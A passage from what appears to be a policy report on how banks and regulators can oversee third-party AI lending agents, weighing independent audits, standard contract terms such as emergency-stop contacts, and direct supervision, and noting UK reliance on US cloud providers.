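Institutions object that supervisors expect them to control things their suppliers won't show them. In the UK survey described at the start, 81% of firms relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about third-party AI. If a bank can't negotiate the terms it wants, the 2023 US guidance advises it to understand what it is giving up, find other ways to reduce the risk, and consider whether to use the supplier.

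A large bank can press for better terms by threatening to take its business elsewhere, while a small lender is often offered the same terms as everyone else. The lending bank is also limited by the terms its vendor can negotiate with the model host. If the host gives the vendor a week's notice of model changes, the vendor can't promise the bank a month.

Providers usually object to inspections by clients on the grounds of confidentiality, security and the fact that many clients share their systems. The last objection is the strongest. If a model host had 2,000 regulated clients and each inspected it for one week a year, about 40 inspections would be under way in any working week. A general search of the host's records might also expose other clients' data.

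Security is a fair reason to withhold details of the model's defences, which could help an attacker, but it doesn't justify denying a client an emergency stop, because the provider can restrict each stop to that client's own traffic. The case for confidentiality is weakest for records of the bank's own loans, because the bank supplied many of the inputs and needs the rest to answer its customers. If a full record would reveal the vendor's methods, the vendor could hand over only the fields that show how the agent read the bureau's code.

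### Testing three possible remedies

#### Independent audit

With an independent audit, one inspector visits the provider and all its clients read the report. This avoids most of the 2,000 visits and protects other clients' data. DORA's technical rules allow financial firms to use shared audits and certificates. For critical functions, however, firms may not rely solely on certificates and the provider's own audit reports over time.

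The main weakness is that an audit goes out of date. An auditor who examined the lending agent in March would have seen a version earlier than 5.2 and could not have found the misread code. Testing practices that continue from one version to the next would be more useful. The auditor could check whether the vendor gave proper notice of its last ten changes, whether its logs contain the bureau's codes, and how long the stop contact took to answer a call at 3 a.m.

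The provider also tends to choose and pay the auditor. An insurer that has to pay for failures would have more reason to insist on a strict inspection. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists as a respondent to the Board's consultation, insures AI agents and has developed a standard for auditing them. But its interest in selling policies also gives it a reason to be less strict, so clients would still need to see what the auditor tested and what went wrong.

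#### Standard terms

Standard terms are the better answer to unequal bargaining power. If a vendor must offer every regulated client the same notice of changes, access to logs and contact for stopping the system, it can't refuse them to a small lender with little leverage. The vendor also has only one set of duties to prepare for. DORA asks firms and suppliers to consider public authorities' standard clauses when they negotiate, but doesn't make them compulsory.

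GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the Board to keep its guidance principles-based and not to let the practices and case studies become prescriptive requirements. This approach lets firms fit controls to their own use of AI, but it also leaves each firm to negotiate with providers alone, which suits large banks better than small ones.

A compromise would be to prescribe a few terms that nearly every institution needs in an emergency and leave the rest open to negotiation. For example, all suppliers of agents might have to provide a contact who can stop the service at any hour, while the bank and vendor negotiate how long to keep old versions. But if nobody answers when a small lender calls that contact, the standard clause gives the lender a good claim for compensation without preventing the loss.

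#### Direct supervision

Regulators can demand information that a provider refuses to give any single client, and can compare incidents across the market. Under the Bank Service Company Act, US agencies can examine many services that a company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself, without first designating the company.

The EU AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models about the models' capabilities and limitations, with an exception for some open-source models. In the lending example, the vendor would get this information from the developer, but the bank would still need a contract to get it from the vendor.

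Direct supervision is best suited to risks that no single client can see, such as a fault in a model that many banks use. It is too slow to stop payouts within a minute, and approving every routine update would delay useful repairs as well as bad changes. Supervisors could instead check that providers preserve evidence, warn clients promptly and test their emergency stops.

A domestic regulator also has limited power over a foreign provider. The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) reports that members of the UK Parliament fear the US could order companies to withhold or withdraw cloud services. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said Amazon and Microsoft may supply as much as 80% of the cloud services the British government buys. Officials don't know exactly how dependent the government is. She also pointed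 to recent White House decisions that blocked Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain.

A US order to stop a service would more likely rest on sanctions or export controls than on the Cloud Act, which Onwurah calls a legal "kill switch". The Act mainly concerns access to data. Whatever the legal basis, a six-month exit clause wouldn't oblige the provider to disobey its own government, and the UK's critical-provider regime covers only suppliers to finance. A hospital or bank that wants to keep working after such an order needs a backup from a provider the order doesn't cover.
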